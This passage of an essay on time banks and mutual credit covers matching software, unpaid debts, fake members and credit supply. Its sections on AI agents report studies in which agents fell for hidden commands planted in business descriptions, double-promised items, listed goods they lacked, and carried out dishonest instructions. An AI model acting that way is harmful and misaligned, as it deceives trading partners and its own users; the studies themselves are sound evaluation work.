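More recent work with Feeding America, a network of food banks, shows that offers can fail when nobody is free to answer them. The network's software used to offer each unexpected donation to one local agency at a time, wait up to 90 minutes for a reply, and give up after four refusals. Nearly a quarter of these donations went to waste, according to Stanford University's *Researchers tap data science to aid volunteering nonprofits* (2026). Small agencies often wanted the food but had nobody to check the messages or fetch it. The software had also learned to favour agencies that usually accepted,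 which gave the small ones even less chance.

The redesign offers each donation to several agencies at once, gives them 45 minutes to respond, and uses a ranking to choose among those that accept. In simulations, this reduced waste and spread the food more fairly. Feeding America has adopted some of the changes, including the shorter wait.

Software can also take over the phone calls that follow a match. Food Drop finds food banks for truckloads that a buyer has rejected. A manager used to check by hand whether each food bank would take the load and then pass on the driver's details. *Automating Food Drop* (2024) describes a platform that does this by text message, though a person at the food bank still has to accept the load.

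Good matching can widen the gap between well-served and badly served places. *Contextual Budget Bandit for Food Rescue Volunteer Engagement* (Tang, Raman and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which an alert algorithm achieved almost 90 percent completion downtown but only 40 percent in some outer suburbs. In the paper's own data, the central area had 720 volunteers nearby, who lived an average of 7.7 kilometres from the pick-up point, while the worst-served area had 85, at an average of 10.6 kilometres. The paper proposes sending more alerts for trips in areas with few volunteers, which did better than standard methods on real and synthetic data. This is a sensible way to share out a limited number of alerts, but it doesn't add volunteers, and the 85 in the worst-served area would each get more messages.

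### AI agents that choose their own partners

All of this software ranks or alerts but leaves the decision to people, whereas personal AI agents would also do the choosing. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) tested whether agents do better when they negotiate freely or when they submit their wishes to a central procedure. A time bank would face a similar choice. Each market had five agents on each side, such as job seekers and companies, and each agent had a list of preferences. When negotiating freely, the agents exchanged messages for up to 30 rounds. Under central matching, the applicants' agents each submitted a ranking, and one of five established procedures made the match. The researchers ran every combination of market, preferences and language model 100 times.

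Central procedures mostly did better than negotiation between agents. In one such procedure, deferred acceptance, applicants apply to their first choice, each company provisionally keeps the best applicant so far, and rejected applicants move down their lists until the rejections stop. A match is stable if no two agents would both prefer each other to the partners they got. Deferred acceptance produced a stable match at least 86 percent of the time in every setting, while negotiation between randomly paired agents never did so more than 60 percent of the time. Negotiation improved when agents could choose whom to talk to, reaching 99 or 100 percent in a few settings, but the results varied greatly with the agents' preferences.

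The agents also reported their true rankings 95 percent of the time under deferred acceptance, compared with about 55 percent for human subjects in a similar experiment. When the agents picked in a random order, they were truthful 99 to 100 percent of the time.

Top trading cycles, the procedure most like the three-way trade among Ruth, Omar and Lena, gave weaker results. Each participant points to what they most want, and everyone in a closed loop trades. Lying can't help here either, yet truthfulness rates for agents running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash were mostly only 70 to 90 percent. In some of the job-market runs, fewer than half the matches were efficient. Hoshino and colleagues deliberately did not tell the agents that honesty was the best strategy, but a time bank could. The researchers also ran the other model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, without extended reasoning, and newer models would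 probably do better. Nobody seems to have tested AI agents on the time-bank algorithm itself, which combines trading loops with an order of priority.

In that experiment every agent knew all the others' preferences, so none had to search. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a larger simulation by Microsoft researchers and a colleague at Arizona State University, included the search. Agents for up to 100 customers looked for a restaurant or contractor among 300 businesses, each with its own agent. A customer might want a particular dish and outdoor seating. An order was worth a fixed sum minus its price if it met all the customer's requirements, and nothing if it didn't. The customer's agent could search, ask questions, receive offers and pay.

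When the researchers gave each agent the three best-matching businesses, the best models came very close to the highest possible total value. The agents did worse when they had to write their own search queries and page through the results. Lengthening the list from three results to a hundred lowered the customers' total value by 4 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents contacted only a few businesses, however many they saw.

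A time bank would rarely run into this problem. In the scheme with 237 members, an average of three to four people offer each service, and usually none of them is available. The simulation also guaranteed that suitable businesses existed, which a small scheme can't do.

The agents' tendency to accept the first offer is more worrying. When three offers arrived one after another, the models chose the first 60 to 100 percent of the time and the third hardly ever. Bansal and colleagues warn that businesses in such a market would gain more from replying quickly than from improving what they sell. Their companion test of list order used three identical businesses, and if the offers in this test were also identical, the customer lost nothing by taking the first. The models also date from 2025, and current ones may be less likely to take the first offer.

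The otherwise harmless habit of accepting the first offer could hurt a time bank, because every request is also another member's chance to earn. Agents that did this would keep sending work to members who reply at once, and a nurse on night shifts would seldom get any. Requests would pile up on a few people, as they did for the people at the top of VolunteerMatch's list. Feeding America's redesign suggests that agents could instead wait a set time, collect the replies, and choose by a rule that doesn't depend on who replied first.

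Agents also have to read what other people write about themselves. Some of the simulated businesses added false awards or hidden commands to their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted these tricks almost completely, but GPT-4o and two small open models often sent their payments to the businesses that used them. A time bank on a tight budget may want to run a small model, so its coordinator should know about this weakness.

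### People no search can find

Better search helps when an available and willing member never hears about a request. It could have replaced Hounslow's outdated directory, and it can find three-way trades that no coordinator would notice. It can't help when nobody in the scheme offers the service, and it helps only a little when the members who offer it are busy. In the example with 72 members, perfect search would still leave nine in ten requests unmet.

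"The time bank usually has a need for healthy young men," the president of the board in Kent, Ohio, told Truthout. Software could identify the few members who fit that description and alert them whenever someone wants a sofa moved. They would then get most of the heavy work and might leave the time bank.

Pooling would help with services that people can provide by phone or video, such as language lessons or help with forms. If ten schemes of 72 members shared all of these services, the failure rate for them would fall from 90 to 34 percent. Pooling would not help with work that has to be done in person, such as moving a sofa, and many of the members would be strangers to one another.

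AI might also find skills and free time that members could offer but haven't listed. It could ask members what they can do, since many list one service or none, and a personal agent with access to a member's calendar could find free hours that the member hadn't thought to offer. Raising availability from one time in ten to one in five would help a scheme as much as doubling its membership, and it might be easier. Nobody has tested this in a time bank, and a member with a free hour may not want to spend it working for someone else.

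## Free riding, unpaid debts and trust between strangers

In schemes that let people receive help before they give any, it is hard to find members who ran up large debts and left. *The Economics of Local Exchange and Trading Systems* (Schraven, 2000) names such cheating as one of the main fears of people thinking of joining a LETS, but schemes suffered more from other behaviour that people also call free riding.

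### Four kinds of free riding

The best figures on unpaid debts come from the Portland West Time Dollar Exchange, a time bank in Portland, Maine, that ran from 2002 to 2006. *Key Indicators of Time Bank Participation* (Collom, 2012) analysed its records of 6,712 hours of help among 319 members. When the exchange closed, 13.2 percent of members were more than two hours in debit. Most of them owed 20 hours or less, and the larger debts tended to belong to organisations that needed more help than they could give back. More than three times as many members, about 45 percent, had more than two hours of unspent credit. The administrator of a LETS in Innsbruck, Austria, likewise told Schraven they had seen no trend of people joining, running up huge debts and leaving.

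Joining without contributing is far more common. More than half of Hounslow's members never traded, so they left no debts and did little harm beyond cluttering the directory. Members who did trade often traded little. In Portland West, more than half gave and received a combined average of four hours or less per quarter, and nearly half dealt with only one other member.

Poor or unreliable work hurts the member who spent credits on it. Benjamin's *Time Banking In Ithaca, New York* describes a member of the town's time bank who got a young photographer to cover a company function. Many of the pictures were too blurred to use, and the photographer blamed the lighting. The member was angry but thought it would be ridiculous to demand the hours back, and felt disloyal even for raising the matter at a meeting. A founder insisted that members should expect professional standards, but few members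 could say what that meant for an amateur working for credits. No scheme seems to have counted such cases, and a ledger records the hours worked but not the quality of the work.

A member can also trade fairly, keep a balance of zero and still leave all the organising to others. Hounslow had six committee members for 130 people. *Time Banks in the United Kingdom* (Perez-Vega and Miguel, 2022) cites research on English time banks where members were supposed to lead, but coordinators often arranged all the exchanges and made the rules. Time banks can reward people who help out. In Portland West, nearly half the hours went on events and support for programmes, including the time bank's own. But someone still has to organise the helpers, and a scheme can lose that person even when every member's account is in order.

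### Whether unpaid debts closed any scheme

Portland West closed because the agency that hosted it ran out of grant money. The case for blaming unpaid debts is stronger at an Australian LETS that Jackson (1997), in *The Problem Of Over-Accumulation*, calls Baytown. Its elderly founder kept the accounts by hand and removed people's pages from the book when they left. If a departing member was in debit, this erased the debt, but the members who had worked for that person kept the credits they had earned.

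The last newsletter, in late 1994, printed every member's balance. The balances should have summed to zero but came to +2,100 green dollars. Fourteen members held 2,654 dollars in credit, while only three were in debt, by a total of 263 dollars. Members were waiting for about ten dollars' worth of work for every dollar's worth that others still owed. A member trying to spend credits would probably have been asking someone who was also trying to spend them.

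Jackson suggests that trading at Baytown stalled because people would not keep working for credits they couldn't use. Arithmetic mistakes may explain part of the gap in the accounts, though. The newsletter also carried a warning that the scheme would close unless somebody volunteered to run it. Unpaid debts and the lack of a volunteer therefore both contributed to the closure. Better bookkeeping would at least have shown members the debt problem while it was small.

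People disagree about how the original LETS in the Comox Valley ended. The writer Richard Douthwaite, quoted on the wiki page *LETS*, says that Michael Linton's own large debit was a major factor in its collapse. Linton told The Tyee (2009) that it had not collapsed in 1988 but "just stopped being used", like a bicycle left in a shed. Linton has an obvious interest in the gentler version, and Douthwaite gives no figures. They could both be right, because if one person owes much of the total debt, the others can't spend all their credits until that person works, and they may gradually stop trading.

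### When it pays a debtor to stay

A self-interested member who owes hours will stay only if future membership is worth more to them than the work needed to clear the debt. Both can be measured in hours of the member's own work.

Suppose a member thinks an hour of help is worth an hour and a half of their own work. Each hour they receive and pay for leaves them half an hour better off. If they receive *h* hours a year, expect to stay for *y* years and owe *D* hours, repaying makes sense when

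½ × *h* × *y* > *D*.

A member of Portland West who gave and received a combined four hours a quarter would get about eight hours of help a year, for a gain of four hours. Ithaca's time bank lets members owe up to 25 hours. At Portland West's rate of trade, a member who owed that much would have to expect to stay more than six more years for repaying the debt to be worthwhile.

LETS members were in a similar position. In Britain, their purchases averaged only about £32 a year. Schraven puts yearly turnover in Innsbruck at about €60 per member, which equals purchases if the figure counts each trade once. Thomas Greco, who helped run LETSonora in Tucson, Arizona, in the early 1990s, recalls in P2P Foundation's *Why Exchange Alternatives Fail to Thrive* that it never had more than about forty members or a few hundred dollars of trade a month. The table takes monthly trade there as $300 and again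 assumes that purchases are worth one and a half times the effort of earning them.

| Scheme | Bought per member per year | Gain per year | Years needed to justify repaying a debt of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LETSonora | $90 | $45 | 2.2 |
| Innsbruck | €60 | €30 | 3.3 |
| British LETS | £32 | £16 | 6.3 |

The Hounslow member who dreaded "another overdraft" would have owed 100 for a waistcoat. The figures are also minimums, because they leave out people's impatience and the chance that the scheme will close first. On this reckoning, many people with a sizeable debt would gain by leaving.

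A low volume of trade also limits how much a cheat can take. Someone who receives eight hours of help a year and gives none would take about three years to owe 25 hours. If AI made matching much better, members would have more reason to stay, but a dishonest newcomer could reach the credit limit in a few weeks.

### Why opportunists need not destroy mutual credit

Schraven (2001), in *Mutual Credit Systems and the Commons Problem*, adds the cost of a bad reputation to the calculation. If *V* is the value of future membership, *C* the cost of working off the debt and *R* the harm to the debtor's reputation, the debtor stays when

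*V* + *R* > *C*.

Schraven compares members' confidence in their currency to a common pasture. A shepherd who adds a sheep keeps the whole profit, while all the shepherds share the damage to the grass. Similarly, a member who borrows too much gets all the help, while everyone shares the loss. Sellers have little reason to object, because in a scheme of 100 members, someone who does $100 worth of work for a likely defaulter receives 100 credits and bears about $1 of the loss.

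Trade can unravel once members learn that there are more credits than anyone will ever work to redeem, because some people will be left with credits they can't spend. Nobody wants to do the last job before credits become worthless. The credit earned for the job before it then can't be spent either, so nobody wants to do that job, and so on back to the present.

Schraven's answer draws on the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied shared resources that people had managed successfully for a long time. She found that the arrangements for managing them tended to have eight features: clear membership, a match between what people may take and what they must put in, rules that members can change, monitoring, penalties that start small, a way to settle disputes, a government that lets people organise, and, in larger systems, local groups within bigger ones. Schraven argues that a LETS can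 have all eight. The most important rule is that nobody should owe more than the value of the work they will later do. Members have reason to check this themselves, because they don't want to be the last to find out that their credits are worthless.

Friendships also discourage default, because people with friends in the scheme have more to lose, though they lose some confidence each time they meet a cheat. If these encounters are rare and evenly spread, defaults cause everyone a small loss. But if a few honest members meet many cheats, they may start to cheat too and set off a collapse. Schraven therefore thinks an unemployed person with friends in the scheme is a safer recruit than an investment banker without any.

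Schraven argues that schemes should identify bad debts early and charge them to all members. By the end, it was too late to do this at Baytown, because cancelling every credit not matched by a remaining member's debt would have erased nine-tenths of people's savings.

The argument establishes that mutual credit can survive some opportunists. It is harder to tell whether it has done so, because few opportunists seem to have joined. Schraven accepts that existing LETS cannot test the theory, which is about people who join for gain, because most members joined out of conviction. The small sums in the table support this view. Trade alone gave debtors little reason to repay, so those who did were probably moved more by conscience, friendship or embarrassment.

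Schraven also predicts that schemes become more stable as they grow, but less stable once they are too large for gossip to reach everyone. This fits Hounslow, where members distrusted strangers across a large borough, although defaults did not cause that scheme to fail. The four largest American time banks in Xu and colleagues' sample are all still open and show no sign of the predicted decline, but four cases are too few to rule it out.

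### What the usual defences cost

Ithaca's time bank puts members who exceed its credit limit on probation or expels them. But the limit also prevents someone recovering from an operation from getting 30 hours of help before they can give any, and it doesn't make debtors work. Douthwaite writes that no LETS seemed to have found a good way to stop people staying permanently in debit, and that members who had credits quit because debtors had little reason to earn any.

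Enforcing a limit on debt also requires up-to-date accounts. In 1997, some German schemes kept theirs current with record books that members carried. Buyer and seller wrote each trade in the other's book, so the seller could see at once how much the buyer already owed.

Linton preferred to let everyone see everyone's balance. He argued in his article for the Context Institute that a member who avoided earning would find it harder and harder to spend. Open balances cost almost nothing to run, but they rely on sellers to turn down work for which they would receive full credit. They also show neighbours the debts of people who are ill or out of work, without showing the reasons for them. Ithaca's time bank keeps its members' statements confidential.

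Neither defence helps an older woman judge whether it is safe to let a stranger into her house, since a thief can have a perfect balance. Several Hounslow members worried about this, and it calls for vetting people before they join or do certain jobs. British time banks adopted more formal procedures to comply with the law on work with vulnerable people, according to Perez-Vega and Miguel. They also cite a study in which vulnerable members needed so much extra protection or support that members did less for one another, or nothing at all. A coordinator who knows both people can reduce the risk, but that takes time.

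Vetting can also keep out people the scheme hopes to attract. Ithaca's time bank often asked applicants for references and answers to essay questions. Benjamin thinks this put off anyone who wasn't committed. The application must also be harder for people who write poorly or know nobody suitable to vouch for them. After more than a year as a member, Benjamin found that poor people were largely absent, though the main explanation offered is that they were too busy getting by.

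Expulsion protects members from further harm, but an expelled member can no longer work off their debt. In a small scheme, it may also remove the only plumber. Collom notes that many American time banks move the balances of people who leave into a common account. This avoids Baytown's mistake of losing track of debts, but it doesn't replace the work those people owed.

Douthwaite thinks bigger schemes would need enforceable contracts backed by collateral, as in WIR, a Swiss credit network for businesses. A business can pledge property, but few people would do so to get a lift to the hospital. Making the credits enforceable would also weaken Edgar Cahn's case for tax exemption.

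### Reminders, personal limits and reputations

An AI clerk could make some of these defences easier to run, though nobody seems to have tested this in a time bank. Most simply, the clerk could remind members of their debts and suggest ways to repay them. For example, it could tell Omar that he is three hours in debit and that Lena needs a lift on Tuesday. This would help members who have forgotten their debt or don't know how to repay it, but it would do nothing about those who have moved away. Too many messages could also annoy people, as the managers of food-rescue charities feared.

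AI could set a credit limit for each member, following Schraven's rule that people should owe no more than they will later give. A member who has given two hours a month for several years might be allowed 20 hours of debit, and a newcomer three. But a limit based on past work would fall for someone who had just become ill or had a baby. Feeding America's software had a similar flaw when it favoured agencies that usually accepted donations. A coordinator may know why a member has stopped giving, so it would be safer for the AI to suggest limits and the coordinator to set them.

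Reputation summaries could help with poor work. After each exchange, the AI would privately ask both people how it went, then tell other members, for example, that a photographer is friendly and punctual but struggles in dim light. The member with the blurred pictures might have found this easier than complaining at a meeting. But members trade so little that a summary would often be one neighbour's opinion, and everyone could guess whose. Nearly half of those in Portland West dealt with only one other person. In *Building trust*, Krabbe (2015) studied a Tasmanian community exchange as a "reputation currency" and found that it showed promise but could build trust only gradually.

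### Agents that promise the same thing twice

Personal agents would trade in place of people. An agent that pursues only what its owner has asked for is closer to the self-interested trader in Schraven's theory than most LETS members were.

*BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested how such agents treat one another in a simulated market for second-hand goods. Each market had 100 agents, each with an invented owner, a stock of items drawn from eBay listings, and things to buy. The researchers ran three markets for 30 simulated days, each on a different language model, and then copied them. In each copy, one of five models took over the same 20 agents for seven more days. These agents received either ordinary instructions, the same instructions with deadlines, or added orders to exploit other traders. There were 45 runs, one for each combination of market, model and instructions.

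The ordinary instructions told agents to list only items they owned and to describe them truthfully. All five models still tried to promise one item to several buyers, with 71 attempts in total. There were also 34 attempts to list something the seller did not have and nine to overstate an item's condition. Other agents were told to complete at least three sales within five days and two purchases within three days. Under this pressure, attempts to promise one item to several buyers rose to 107, with increases in every model.

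Wang and colleagues also counted deals that both sides confirmed although the item was unavailable or in worse condition than advertised. These made up 15.4 percent of the tested sellers' deals under ordinary instructions and 33.4 percent when the agents were told to exploit others. The share rose from 13.9 to 55.5 percent for GPT-5.4 but only from 13.1 to 16.2 percent for the newer GPT-5.5, so a scheme's organisers would need to test the model they planned to use.

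The platform's completion rate was a poor indicator of exploitation, at 86 percent when agents had ordinary instructions and 83 percent when they were told to exploit others. The agents' average weekly earnings rose from $20 to $33, mostly from sales of items they had never held. When the researchers recalculated the results assuming that buyers who inspected an item before confirming would notice any problem and refuse it, exploiting others raised weekly earnings only slightly, from $17.65 to $18.18.

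In a time bank, an agent might make a double promise by offering Omar's only free Saturday to two neighbours. Software could prevent this by blocking the day in his calendar after the first promise. The simulated platform did not reserve items in this way, so sellers had to keep track of their own commitments. A time bank could also transfer credits only after the person who received the help, not their agent, confirms it. This would have given the member with the blurred photographs a chance to object, but it would not protect someone whose driver fails to turn up for a hospital appointment.

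How honestly agents behave also depends on what people ask them to do. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, paid people according to the die rolls they reported. About 95 percent were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. Only 12 to 16 percent stayed honest when they could instead set a machine's goal somewhere between accuracy and profit, without having to tell it to lie. In further experiments with written instructions, language models carried out fully dishonest requests far more often than human agents did. Explicitly banning the particular kind of cheating reduced the models' compliance but usually did not end it.

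The participants played for small sums and did not have to face a neighbour afterwards, so the effect might be weaker in a time bank. But if embarrassment helps keep debtors honest, agents could reduce that embarrassment. Omar might be ashamed to tell Lena he is busy when he isn't, but he could more easily tell his agent to keep his weekends free and let it make the excuses.

### Members who do not exist

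AI makes it easier to create fake members. In a time bank that lets members owe up to 25 hours, a cheat could open ten accounts under false names and have each transfer 25 hours to the cheat's real account for work that never took place. The cheat would then have 250 hours to spend on help from real people. All balances would still sum to zero, and to the coordinator the accounts would look like eleven busy members. The fake members could also praise the cheat's work, which would distort any reputation summary.

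Credit limits don't protect against someone who opens several fake accounts, because each new account brings a new limit. References and essay questions used to make this fraud slow work, but a language model can write ten applications in minutes and then keep up the correspondence for each one.

A scheme can respond by asking for proof of personhood, which is evidence that an account belongs to a real person who has no other account. Passports can provide it, but then the scheme must hold everyone's identity details and turn away people without papers. An iris scan can show whether someone has enrolled before without requiring them to give a name, but it needs special equipment and many people would refuse it. Existing members can vouch for newcomers, which works as long as the members who vouch are real. The scheme can also have everyone meet in small groups at the same time in different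 places, because nobody can attend two meetings at once.

A small time bank can get much of this protection by having every newcomer attend an orientation session in person. The risk grows if several schemes pool services that members provide by phone or video, because members may know someone in another town only by name and voice. The schemes would then have to trust one another's checks and share some record of who had left in debt. Otherwise, a person who owed 25 hours in one town could start again at zero in the next.

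## Imbalanced accounts and the supply of credit

The Portland West exchange ended with far more members in credit than in debit. Members who take too little are a bigger threat to schemes like this than members who take too much, because a member can earn only when somebody else asks for something. Omar can't clear his debit by driving people if nobody wants a lift.

Some people want help but trade less because they worry about running out of credits. A larger supply of credit can get them trading again, but it doesn't lead people to trade if they don't want any help.

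### The babysitters of Capitol Hill

The best-known shortage of credits happened in a babysitting co-op on Capitol Hill in Washington, D.C. Parents founded it in the late 1950s, and it grew from about 20 families in the early 1960s to more than 200 in the early 1970s. They babysat for one another and paid in scrip, a private paper currency, at one unit per half-hour. Two members, one of them a US Treasury economist, described the co-op's troubles in a short journal article, Sweeney and Sweeney (1977), *Monetary Theory and the Great Capitol Hill Baby Sitting Co-op Crisis*.

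Each new family received 20 hours' worth of scrip and had to return the same amount on leaving. Families also paid 14 hours a year towards administration. The co-op paid some of this to the members who matched sitters with parents, and saved the rest. With 200 families, the fee would bring in 2,800 hours a year. If the co-op spent only 2,400 of them, the average family would lose two hours of scrip a year, even though nobody had decided to shrink the supply.

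Couples who felt short of scrip stayed home and looked for chances to babysit. But a couple could earn scrip only when another couple went out, so their efforts to save left them all with fewer chances to earn. The co-op tried to fix this with rules, including one that told every couple to go out at least once every six months, but the rules failed. It then gave new families 30 hours of scrip while still asking for only 20 back. Couples felt able to spend again, and sitters found work.

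The new rule kept adding scrip after the shortage had ended. Every family that joined and later left put ten more hours into circulation than it took out. If 200 such families came and went, the remaining families would hold 2,000 extra hours. Within a few years most couples had all the scrip they expected to need, so few wanted to give up an evening to earn more, and parents who wanted to go out couldn't find a sitter.

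The economist Paul Krugman made the co-op famous as a parable about recessions, in which printing money solves the problem. Marginal Revolution's *The baby sitting co-op story, examined in light of the original source* (2011) points out that this version leaves out that the co-op's own budget had caused the shortage and that a glut followed. The full story is a better guide for a time bank because it shows how well-meant rules led to both a shortage and a glut.

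The babysitting co-op also shows how easily members can misread a glut of scrip. The price of an hour's babysitting was fixed, so it could not rise when scrip became plentiful, and the only visible sign was a lack of sitters. The Sweeneys, in a passage reproduced in kitchen table math's *boom and bust* (2011), wrote that few members saw the problem as monetary and most thought that others "are not doing their part". A coordinator who hears that nobody will help could likewise blame free riding when members have too many credits. The parents would have learned more from calculating the amount of scrip per family than from adding another rule about duty.

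The co-op is only one case, but Hens, Schenk-Hoppé and Vogt (2007), in *The Great Capitol Hill Baby Sitting Co-op*, modelled it and tested the model against people's behaviour in a laboratory. The results strongly supported the model. However, the model assumes that people lose nothing by providing the service, so the experiment provides little evidence about the glut, when couples preferred an evening at home to more scrip.

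### Members who gave but would not receive

The Capitol Hill parents wanted evenings out, but when two faith communities in Toledo launched a time bank together, they found plenty of people with skills to offer and hardly anyone who would accept help. The time bank's founder told Xu and colleagues that members didn't think it right to receive something they could have paid for or been given. It lasted only a few months.

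Members of Bridging the Bayous, a time bank that Catholic Charities ran in Louisiana, also left their credits unspent. The coordinator presented the time bank as a way to make social connections, but members disliked having to expect something in return for giving. "They felt it was selfish," the coordinator recalled. The time bank closed after a few months.

Xu and colleagues also heard the opposite complaint. The founder of River City Time Bank said people wanted "to be served and not to serve". The researchers trace both attitudes to a society where people know only markets and charity, and have little practice at giving and taking as equals. This explanation may be right, but it is hard to test because it covers both too much giving and too little. All three accounts come from organisers, and without the ledgers nobody can tell whether the Toledo members would have asked for help once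 they knew one another better.

A high number of exchanges can hide this problem in a new time bank. In records from the platform hOurworld, Xu and colleagues found that young time banks devoted as much as 90 percent of their exchanges to supporting the time bank itself. Members earn credits for work such as keeping the accounts or staffing a stall, so the ledger looks busy. But those credits are useful only if other members will provide services in return, and earning them this way gives members no practice in asking a neighbour for help.

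### How many credits members need

Kash, Friedman and Halpern (2012) modeled the co-op's troubles mathematically in *Optimizing Scrip Systems*. They had in mind computer networks whose users share files or processing power, but the model fits any group with a fixed price.

In each round, one randomly chosen member wants a job done and needs at least one credit to pay for it. Some of the other members can do the job, and those who are willing volunteer. One volunteer, chosen at random, does the job and receives the credit. The buyer gains more from the job than the worker loses by doing it, so every completed job makes the group better off.

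Members work so they can pay for help later. Someone with no credits is keen to earn one, while someone with plenty would rather wait, because another credit would sit unused for a long time. Kash and colleagues prove that, in a large group of patient members, each person can do nearly as well as possible by working whenever their balance is below a certain number, called their threshold, and stopping when they reach it.

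Suppose everyone has a threshold of four. Credits move around at random as people buy and sell, and in the long run every way of dividing them among the members is equally likely. From this it follows that the share of members holding *i* credits is very close to

λ*ⁱ* / (1 + λ + λ² + λ³ + λ⁴),

where λ is whatever number makes the average holding come out right. If members hold two credits on average, λ is 1, and each balance from zero to four is equally common. One member in five then has nothing. If they hold one credit on average, λ is about 0.57, and 46 percent have nothing.

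A request from a member with no credits fails even if ten people are willing to do the job. In a large group someone is almost always willing, so the share of requests that succeed is close to the share of members who have credits. In an example from Kash and colleagues, 1,000 willing members who can each do one job in a hundred can together meet 99.99 percent of requests.

A typical time bank is far smaller. In the earlier example of a 237-member scheme, the chance that a particular person both offered a service and was free was 0.0015. The last column of the table combines that figure with the model.

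| Average holding | Members with no credits | Members who have stopped working | Requests met in a very large scheme | Requests met with 237 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 5% | 54% | 16% |
| 2 | 20% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| 3 | 5% | 46% | 95% | 17% |

In the large scheme, more requests succeed at each higher average in the table. In the small scheme, fewer succeed when the average rises from two credits to three. More buyers can pay, but almost half the members are unwilling to work, and the scheme already had too few suitable people. If everyone in the small scheme could pay and were willing to work, 30 percent of requests would succeed. Even at the best of the three averages, the scheme loses about a third of those trades because credits are in the wrong accounts.

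These results apply to mutual credit if the "average holding" in the table is treated as the credit limit. With a limit of two hours, a member with a threshold of four stops working at a balance of +2. This assumes that members are willing to borrow up to the limit. Those who dread debt, as some Hounslow members did, act as if their limit were zero, so a scheme can be short of credit even when it sets high limits.

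### When nobody will work for a credit

The threshold in the table is fixed at four, but members have less reason to save when credits are easy to earn, so their thresholds fall as the supply rises. Suppose the average holding is two and everyone's threshold drops from four to three. Only 12 percent of members now have no credits, but 42 percent have stopped working. If the threshold drops to two, members with more than two credits spend them and members with fewer earn them until everyone has exactly two. Trade then stops because nobody will work for a third credit.

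Kash and colleagues call this a monetary crash. They prove that above a critical average holding, the only stable outcome is that nobody works. The change is abrupt because one member's threshold affects another's. When some people stop working at a lower balance, the others face less competition for jobs, and more buyers can pay them. Credits become easier to earn, so the others lower their thresholds too. The scheme performs best just below the critical average, where thresholds stop falling while people are still working. Just above it, they keep falling until nobody works.

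In the model, the crash happens because prices are fixed. If parents on Capitol Hill could have asked for two units of scrip per half-hour, the surplus scrip would have bought less babysitting, and parents would have had a reason to earn more. Kash and colleagues expect that prices free to change would rise and prevent a crash, though they warn of speculation, booms and busts.

Argentina's barter clubs let prices move. The first one opened near Buenos Aires in 1995, and members came to trade food, clothes and services for printed notes called *créditos*. After the government restricted withdrawals from banks in December 2001, people without cash joined in large numbers, and estimates for 2002 run as high as 2.5 million participants. Several networks printed notes, forgers added more, and no single body controlled the total. Prices in *créditos* soared, and by the end of 2002 most of the clubs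 had closed.

If prices are free to adjust, they can offset a single increase in the supply of notes. When the number of notes doubles once and prices double with it, a note buys half as much but is still worth earning. In Argentina new notes kept coming, so a woman who sold her bread for *créditos* one week could buy less with them the next and had good reason to keep the bread. Forged and official notes push prices up in the same way, so the inflation alone can't show which did more damage. A time bank with a central ledger isn't vulnerable to forged paper, but fake members who run up debts would have much the same effect.

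### Savers and altruists

The model also covers hoarders, who collect credits for their own sake and will always work to earn another, and altruists, who will do any job whether or not the other person can pay. Both are generous with their time, but they have opposite effects on everyone else.

Suppose Ruth gives two hours a week and never asks for anything. If the bookkeeper credits her for the work, she has the same effect as a hoarder. In a mutual credit scheme with 20 members, where each can owe up to three hours, the other 19 can owe 57 hours in total. If they spend their credit on Ruth's help, she will hold all 57 hours within about seven months. The others will then be at their limit and unable to buy anything from anyone. The members in Toledo and Louisiana who banked their hours were doing this on a small scale.

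If Ruth instead asks the bookkeeper not to record her work, she is an altruist. Her neighbours get their fences mended and keep their credits, but they have less reason to earn more. Kash and colleagues prove that a little altruism makes ordinary members better off, but a lot can stop them from working at all. In their example, each person can meet one request in a hundred, and it takes more than 1,145 altruists to guarantee that nobody else has a reason to work. Most time banks have fewer members than that, so hoarding is the more realistic danger for them.

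A scheme with hoarders needs more credit in circulation, while one with many altruists needs less. Hoarders also make a crash less likely, since somebody will always accept a credit, though people may lose interest in hoarding once credits are easy to get. So a coordinator has to know whether the most generous members are recording their hours before deciding whether to raise or lower the supply.

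### How credit moved in Brno and in Kenya

Balances also depend on who trades with whom, which is random in the model. *Transaction network analysis for studying Local Exchange Trading Systems (LETS)* (Fraňková, Fousek and colleagues, 2014) uses two years of records from RozLEŤSe, a LETS in the Czech city of Brno. Of its 134 accounts, 89 had ever traded. They made 1,347 trades worth about 263,000 units, and a unit was roughly equal to a Czech crown, or four euro cents.

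Seven members took part in trades that made up more than 85 percent of the total value. Only 28 percent of that trade was among the seven. The rest was with other members, who relied on the seven for most of their chances to earn and spend.

The researchers then deleted the busiest member's trades from the records and recalculated everyone else's balance. The second most important member had earned much of their income from the busiest one, and without it their account no longer stayed near zero. When the researchers deleted this member's trades as well, two other accounts fell into debit and a third accumulated credits, though none of the three members had changed their behaviour. This exercise probably overstates the damage, because real people would look for new partners, but in a thin market they might not find any.

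One purchase can also unbalance an account for a long time. The largest sales in Brno, a second-hand car and an industrial vacuum cleaner, cost 5,000 units each. Half of the active members bought and sold less than 2,000 units' worth in the two years. A typical member who bought the car on credit would need many years to repay it at that rate.

Almost all the active members in Brno belonged to one network in which credit could travel from any person to any other. The rest had only bought or only sold. Sarafu, a digital community currency in Kenya, was much larger, with about 40,000 users in 2020 and the first half of 2021. Mattsson, Criscione and Takes (2023) traced its payments in *Circulation of a digital community currency* and found that it circulated mostly within separate local areas, among people with different livelihoods. Circulation depended on loops through which units could return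 to people who had spent them, and local institutions were often hubs.

A scheme can have the right amount of credit overall and still run short in one place. If people in one village mostly buy from the next village and sell little there, they will run out of units. Issuing more to everybody will refill their accounts only for a while unless they have something the other village wants to buy.

### Five ways to rebalance accounts

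**Raising the credit limit** is the simplest remedy when members want help but can't pay for it. It works like the extra scrip on Capitol Hill. It is easier to reverse than handing out coupons, because the scheme can later lower the limit for new purchases without taking credits from anyone. It doesn't help members who refuse to go into debt. Kash and colleagues also favour letting people borrow, as long as nobody can escape a debt by rejoining under a new name.

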